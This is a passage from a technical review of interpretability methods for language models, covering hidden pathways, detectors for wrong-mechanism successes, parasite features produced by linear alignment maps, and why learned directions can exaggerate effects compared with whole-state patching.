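Some divergence has no effect on the output. Let ψ be the part of the network after the site, and X a set of hidden states. Adding a vector v is harmless to the output if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

Grant and colleagues call the set of all such vectors the behavioural null space. It includes the null space of the next weight matrix. An example in their conference slides uses a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to the hidden state changes neither output, because the two changes cancel in each row. But it changes the individual products of weights and activations, so it could still mislead someone studying those.

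Divergence from natural states is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the intervention. The slides distinguish between claiming to have found "a" pathway that does something and claiming to have found "the" pathway that does it. A hidden pathway is a problem only for the second claim.

A small network from the paper illustrates the problem. Its hidden state has four numbers, and the next layer has three units, each of which sets negative results to zero:

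- 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5
- h2 − 0.5
- h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units sum to more than 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two kinds of input. To turn B into A, the patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Hidden state | Three units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
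| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first kind, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patched states are divergent, and both change the answer to A. The first does so only through the third unit, which is 0 on every natural input. The second produces the same unit values as a natural A input. So the same patch can change the answer through a hidden pathway on some inputs and through a normally active unit on others.

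Grant and colleagues note that the first success disappears if they move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and conclude that divergence caused the success. But both patched states have the same nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network gives it a total of 0, so the correction would also remove the second success. The network doesn't classify even the average of its own A states as an A, so closeness to natural states doesn't guarantee natural behaviour.

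Divergence can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal that can push the answer to a third class, C. After the first patch, any signal above 0.75 changes the answer to C, while the unpatched states need a signal of at least 1.25. An experiment that used only signals no stronger than 0.75 would not detect this difference.

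### Training the map to stay in range

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second goal to DAS, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they find natural hidden states whose variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average them to get a target, h_CL. With ĥ as the patched state, the loss is

L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term of L_CL penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. Training minimizes ε L_CL plus the usual DAS loss, where ε sets the weight of L_CL. On the price task, few prompts in the dataset had the required values, so the researchers generated a suitable one for each swap. With a small ε, divergence fell without a drop in IIA.

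They also tried a version of the new loss that applies only to the coordinates assigned to variables, on a small network that sorts artificial data into ten classes. They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of points has to move to match another. Along the two dimensions that mattered, the divergence was 0.032 with the ordinary DAS loss and 0.007 with the new loss alone, while IIA was above 0.99 with both. Maps trained with the new loss also worked better on classes left out of training.

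Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variance in IIA on new classes. But the runs used three different combinations of losses, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between those combinations.

The method needs natural examples of every combination of values, but some combinations never occur in the OR algorithm. Averaging can also produce a bad target, as it would with the two A states in the small network. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden pathway may remain even when divergence is reduced, and they left open how to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

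### Planting hidden pathways in language models

To test a method for distinguishing the mechanisms behind interventions, researchers need interventions whose mechanism they already know. To create them, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B). Each planted unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and activates only above a threshold, which they set slightly higher than the largest sum on any benchmark prompt. For example, if the sum never exceeds 3 on those prompts, the threshold might be 3.2. The units therefore stay inactive until an intervention pushes the network past its normal range.

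One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that", and the other was to choose "is" or "are" after a prompt such as "The keys near the cabinet". Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

- **Silent:** the new units affect the output directly.
- **Hijack:** they drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** they drive 64 existing neurons.
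- **In-range:** they drive 128 existing neurons but never push any of them outside its normal range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Across 928 configurations, Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, including whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and several forms of DAS. They then switched the planted units off and compared the answers. If an intervention gave the expected answer only with the units on, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. Exact labels like these are impossible for pathways that arise naturally.

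### Testing the layers after the patch

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the patched site. Its main version has four steps:

1. Run ordinary prompts and record the normal range of each later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its lead over the alternative in logits.
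3. Run it again, but clamp every later neuron to its normal range for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped results of earlier ones.
4. Divide the lead lost by the typical lead on ordinary prompts.

Suppose "she" leads "he" by 5 after a patch, but "he" leads by 1 after clamping. Clamping has shifted the lead by 6, and the typical lead is 4, so the patch scores 6/4 = 1.5. A patch whose divergence has no effect on later neurons scores 0. The detector computes these scores without using the labels.

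Liu and Chen compared detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If two wrong-mechanism successes score 1.5 and 0.4 and two genuine ones score 0.6 and 0, the detector ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

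The obvious alternative is to measure, at the site itself, how far the patched state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried two measures: the distance to the nearest natural state, and the local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states. The results were almost identical, so the table includes only the local-PCA distance. "Visible" refers to the three versions in which single neurons leave their normal range.

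| Model and task | Distance at site, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 |
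| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Distance from natural states at the intervention site was often worse than guessing at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, because these tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change to the state alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. This is a problem for methods that only keep the patched state close to natural ones, including the counterfactual latent loss.

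The clamping results are weaker than they appear. In the silent version, clamping switches off the planted units, which is nearly the same way Liu and Chen created the labels, so they treat that version as a sanity check. The scores are also averages over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions from all configurations, clamping's AUROC for GPT-2 on the visible gender pathways fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

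Clamping usually failed on in-range pathways, which are the harder test. Another version of clamping first moves the later layers' activations towards combinations seen in natural runs, then clamps them. This raised AUROC on in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen, but AUROC was still only 0.57 for gender in GPT-2 and 0.48 for gender in Qwen.

### How often DAS uses a planted pathway

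When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on the gender task got more than half of their lead from those pathways. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, but 46 to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47 to 76% in Qwen. These results show that a search trained only on outputs will often settle on a hidden pathway if one exists, even though the map is a single direction. They don't indicate how common hidden pathways are, because Liu and Chen made theirs strong enough to be easy to exploit.

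In GPT-2, Liu and Chen largely prevented this by penalizing unusual activity in the layers after the patch. On the gender task, the share of successes that depended mainly on visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when they barred DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still came mainly from planted pathways.

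### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then ran the clamping test on the original models, with indirect object identification as a third task in all but Pythia-1.4B. A score above 1 means that activity outside the normal range supplied more than a typical lead. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen.

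Liu and Chen also tried a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction DAS normally finds or the directions along which hidden states vary most. If the genuine signal lay only in the excluded directions, any success would have to come from something else. In Pythia-6.9B, when they excluded the usual DAS direction and just one high-variation direction, the search succeeded 2,232 times, and no success scored above 1. They infer that the genuine signal extends over more directions than they had excluded, as Wu and colleagues had argued in the dispute over GPT-2.

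Qwen was the exception. On agreement, about 30% of successes scored above 1 when one direction of high variation was excluded (49 of 154) or four were (47 of 155), but only 2 of 55 did when 32 were excluded. All the cases with one or four excluded came from the final token at a single layer, and they involved ordinary neurons driven too far rather than normally silent ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may react to the clamping itself. The candidates are a reason to distrust restricted searches, but hardly evidence against ordinary DAS, which produced only 2 such cases in 808 successes at the same token and layer.

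The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 flagged 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of values was unusual. Range checks may also miss parasite features because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, a patched state can land in a region the model naturally reaches on other inputs.

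The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it doesn't cover pathways through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found signs of such pathways in six small unmodified models. They compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites, each a region of the sentence at one layer. At 4,300 of these sites, DAS moved the output towards the source's answer, but whole-state patching had no significant effect in that direction, even when they also patched a second region.

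A learned direction can raise the last token's attention to the patched token where copying the whole state would leave it low. The patched state need not be extreme, because a swap along one direction never changes the hidden state by more than the distance between the base and source states. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention at its values from the base run, 75% of the total DAS effect at these sites disappeared. The median effect was only 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

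## False positives from linear maps

The map's flexibility can't explain cases where patching a single direction changes a model's answer at a site where patching the whole state has no effect, because the map is only a rotation. Two papers from November 2026 examine how linear maps produce such results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can make a model appear to use a variable it doesn't use. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that training can also exaggerate a variable's effect, whether or not the model uses it.

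### Joining two unrelated directions

In an algorithm, one rule sets a variable's value from the input and another determines how the variable affects the answer. Sutter and colleagues define a direction in the hidden state for each rule. Along the discriminative direction, every hidden state where the variable is "true" lies on one side of a threshold and every state where it is "false" lies on the other. States far enough along the steering direction produce the answer that goes with "true", and states far enough the opposite way produce the answer that goes with "false". A parasite feature uses a difference along the discriminative direction to move the state along the steering direction, although the network itself doesn't connect the two.

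Their example is an algorithm that no competent model of English should follow. It gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Suppose the network's hidden state is (g, n), where g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and has no effect on the verb. The network produces a plural verb only if n is above 0, and n is always −1 here because all the subjects are singular.

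The alignment map that turns (g, n) into (g, n − g) is linear and invertible. If we assign its first coordinate to gender, swaps have these results:

| Base and source | Base's coordinates | After the swap | New n | Network's verb | Algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine, feminine | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | Plural | Plural |
| Feminine, masculine | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | −3 | Singular | Singular |
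| Masculine, masculine | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | Singular | Singular |
| Feminine, feminine | (1, −2) | (1, −2) | −1 | Singular | Plural |

The swap changes g but must preserve n − g, so n changes by the same amount. With a masculine base and a feminine source, n rises from −1 to 1 and the verb becomes plural, even though both subjects are singular.

In the last row, the network and the algorithm disagree. Swaps between two subjects of the same gender change nothing, so the network keeps its singular verb where the algorithm requires a plural. *Parasite Features* proves only that such swaps leave the output unchanged, which matches the algorithm only if the network gives the algorithm's answers without intervention. In the gender experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the map to leave the output unchanged on same-gender pairs. The gender algorithm is therefore not an exact abstraction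 of the model, but this problem doesn't arise for tasks that the network solves.

### When a suitable map exists

With any invertible linear map, a swap of one coordinate has the form

h′ = h_base + (r · h_source − r · h_base) w

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. Invertibility requires only that r · w = 1. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). Sutter and colleagues set r to the discriminative direction and add λ times the steering direction to w. If the two directions are at right angles, λ has to be large enough for swaps between classes to push every state past the steering threshold, but small enough for swaps within a class to push none across it. Such a λ exists if

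G / S > (M + t) / 2D

Here D is the discriminative threshold, S is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction, t is the steering threshold, M is the largest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction, and G is the smallest distance from any state to the steering threshold.

Suppose g varies between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine subjects and between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine ones, n varies between −1.2 and −0.8, and the steering threshold is 0.1. A swap between genders changes g by at least 1.8 and may have to raise n by 1.3, so λ must be at least 0.72. A swap within a gender changes g by at most 0.2 and must move n by less than 0.7, so λ must be below 3.5. Any λ between these bounds satisfies the condition, whether or not the network connects the two directions.

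Rotations need more favourable geometry, because r and w have to be the same direction. In the original example, the best rotation raises n only from −1 to 0, which isn't enough for a plural verb. If g were −2 or 2, it would raise n to 1. The theorem for rotations therefore requires D to exceed M + t, and the states in each class to vary little along both directions. (The published proof subtracts the two directions where it should add them, but correcting this leaves the theorem intact.)

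The illusion reported in GPT-2 small is a special case in which the discriminative direction has no downstream effect. A parasite feature requires only that the two directions be causally unrelated, a term that Sutter and colleagues don't define formally. They consider it enough that the concepts are unrelated in the training data, or that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the steering threshold. Researchers can easily judge that gender and verb number are unrelated in English, but such judgments are much harder for an algorithm they seriously believe a model might use, which is where they most need a test.

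### Gender and verb number in Pythia

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the hidden state and then stretches a two-dimensional plane within it. The intervention copies one coordinate of that plane. The stretch adds three parameters, an angle and two scaling factors, but it lets the map read one direction and write to another.

Sutter and colleagues trained these maps on 400 sentence pairs at the last token of the subject in Pythia-1B, and tested them on 50 new pairs. The maps made gender control verb number in many layers, most strongly in layer 4, and more consistently than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best log odds-ratio was 2.83 with the stretch and 2.03 with a rotation, so the swaps changed the odds by factors of about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did slightly better, with 2.53 against 2.46. Ordinary DAS with a single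 direction can therefore find this nonsensical feature too. It is unknown why rotations did so well in GPT-2 medium.

A model might store a real variable in a form that rotations miss, so the stretched map's advantage doesn't show that a feature is parasitic. Sutter and colleagues therefore moved the hidden states of random test prompts to points all over the learned plane and recorded how the output changed. In the gender plane, masculine and feminine prompts differed along one diagonal, while singular and plural outputs differed along the other. The worked example has the same layout. Its masculine and feminine states, at (−1, 0) and (1, −2), differ along a falling diagonal, but the verb depends on the sum of the coordinates, which increases along a rising diagonal.

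As a control, they trained the same kind of map on actual grammatical number agreement, as in "key" and "keys". In its best layer, the log odds-ratio was 4.3, and singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones. We should expect this of a variable the model uses, because its ordinary values should already lead to the ordinary outputs. However, the contrast with the gender plane is partly due to the task design, because all the subjects in the gender task are singular and so their prompts had to lie in the singular region.

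### The carry variable

Addition is a more serious case because researchers had proposed the variable themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables in language models. It includes the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, adding the tens digits, and storing whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the carry variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it.

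Using a linear map that could stretch as well as rotate, Sutter and colleagues found a plane in layer 20 where copying one coordinate changed the answer as the algorithm predicts. When they mapped the plane, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, in a region where moving the state didn't change the answer. Moving the state into the regions on either side, along the other diagonal, raised or lowered the answer by 10. This fits a direction that shifts the answer up or down better than it fits a carry, which has only two values. Without this check, the plane would have looked like a real variable that rotations were too limited to find.

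Removing the plane from the hidden state lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The model evidently doesn't need the carry information in that plane, although the paper acknowledges that language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

In the most convincing check, Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the carry raise or lower the answer by an arbitrary number n instead of 10. For every n from 1 to 9, the maps were right at least 96.6% of the time. No method of addition carries a 3, so this check works like the control tasks in CausalGym. If a map can make the carry change the answer by any amount, its success with 10 is almost no evidence for a carry variable. The model may still have one, perhaps in a non-linear form, but it is probably not in this plane.

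Testing on new inputs doesn't rule out these false positives. In another experiment with Llama, a map made the topic of a review control its sentiment, so that copying "food" into a positive review of a concert made the model favour "negative". On nouns and adjectives that were not in the map's training data, the swap changed the odds by a factor of about 37. The map had learned a general rule, although there is no reason to expect the model to follow it.

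Nobody knows how many published variables are parasitic. Most published searches used rotations, and Sutter and colleagues know of no other work that uses their class of maps. They also point out that a parasite feature is harmless when nobody would propose the algorithm it imitates, as with gender and verb number.

### How a part can exceed the whole

The other problem can affect variables that a model uses. In CausalGym's published results, DAS had a median effect between 2.1 and 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. This is puzzling because whole-state patching copies the entire hidden state, including the part that DAS copies.

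Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how copying part of a hidden state can change the output more than copying all of it. They divide the difference between the source's and the base's hidden states into perpendicular parts. If the output changes roughly in proportion to the state, the effects of copying the parts add up to the effect of copying the whole. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

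Suppose the source's state differs from the base's by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the state's two numbers. The direction (0.924, 0.383) lies halfway between that difference and (1, 1), the direction in which the output rises fastest.

| What the patch copies | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| The position along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Everything perpendicular to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
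| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |

The second number is the same in both inputs, yet copying the learned direction raises it by 0.354. Copying the rest of the state lowers it by the same amount, so copying the whole state removes the extra effect. If the output depended only on the second number, patching the whole state would have no effect, while patching the halfway direction would have an effect of 0.5, as in the null-space illusion.

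If θ is the angle between the change in the state and the direction the output depends on, the best single direction has

½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. At 45° this is 1.21. At the last hidden state before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of about 80° on tasks with two possible answers, which allows an effect more than three times too large. An estimate from this angle, made before training any direction, was typically within 2 to 6% of the largest effect they could find.

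### Changing only the training objective

DAS normally minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the target word becomes more probable, so training keeps favoring interventions that push the output further toward that word. To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at the last hidden state of fourteen models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using two losses and the same starting directions. They scaled the effects so that replacing the whole input has an effect of 1. Patching the whole last hidden state also has an effect of exactly 1, because the output depends only on that state.

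With a cross-entropy loss, the median effect of DAS was between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model, where 1 is the effect of replacing the input. With a squared error that is smallest at 1, DAS typically ended within 3% of that value. Earlier in the network, where a site usually contributes only part of the total effect, DAS trained with the same squared error still produced a larger effect than patching the whole state. Changing the target to the effect of whole-state patching at each site largely removed this excess.

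Because training pushes a learned effect towards the target set by the loss, the researcher's choice of loss largely determines the effect's size. That size therefore doesn't measure how much the site contributes to the model's normal behaviour. Reaching the target also doesn't show that the direction corresponds to the right variable.

CausalGym's results fit this account. Probes and mean differences, which aren't trained to change the output, rarely had a larger effect than whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and the source, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected this and reran those tasks on models with up to 410 million parameters. Probes and mean differences rose to 96–100% of the effect of whole-state patching, while DAS remained at 1.9 to 3.7 times that effect. The error therefore made probes look weaker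 than they are in the published comparison, but it doesn't explain why DAS exceeds whole-state patching.

IIA can hide this excess because it measures only whether the answer changes, not how far the output moves. The excess may also appear as an implausibly high IIA. At the last hidden state, whole-state patching has the same accuracy as the model on the source inputs. DAS was significantly more accurate than that in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect was too large. This could partly explain why some IIAs exceed the model's own accuracy, as in Alpaca. A direction that moves the output further than the model does can correct answers that the model narrowly gets wrong.

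### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or in addition to patching one other region of the same layer.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and don't treat any excess as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect, don't take a learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

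They also suggest repeating the learned patch with later attention held fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention. They illustrate the check with Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", where 1 is again the effect of replacing the whole input:

| Site | DAS | Whole-state patching | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
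| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| Last hidden state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

DAS alone makes "cherished" in layer 10 look more important than "sweet" in either layer. Patching the whole state reverses this ranking, and holding attention fixed removes 89% of DAS's effect at "cherished".

The same comparison would help interpret the 2025 competition in which Arad and colleagues reported that more flexible maps outperformed DAS. A higher score might mean that a map locates the variable better, or only that it has a stronger effect on the output.

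A feature can be right even when its direction has a larger effect than the whole state. One example is the direction for name order in GPT-2 small's residual stream. Its effect is exaggerated, but independent evidence from the attention heads supports it, so it is probably close to the direction the model uses.

The check can also expose some wrong features. Copying the whole hidden state from "woman" to "man" leaves the subject singular, so the verb should stay singular. The check would flag a learned direction that makes the verb plural.

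The check doesn't work for the carry variable, however. At the last token, copying the whole state in late layers should make the model answer 29, the source's sum, but the algorithm requires 81. The hand-built equality network has the same problem, because swapping E1 should produce True even though both inputs produce False. Tanyel and Ayvaz used only tasks in which the required answer is the source's own. Their reference therefore doesn't cover the most informative tests of an algorithm, which change one variable and combine it with the base's other variables. They leave open how causal abstraction could require that the network itself produce the effect. To check the carry variable, researchers still have to map the plane, remove it and try arbitrary targets.
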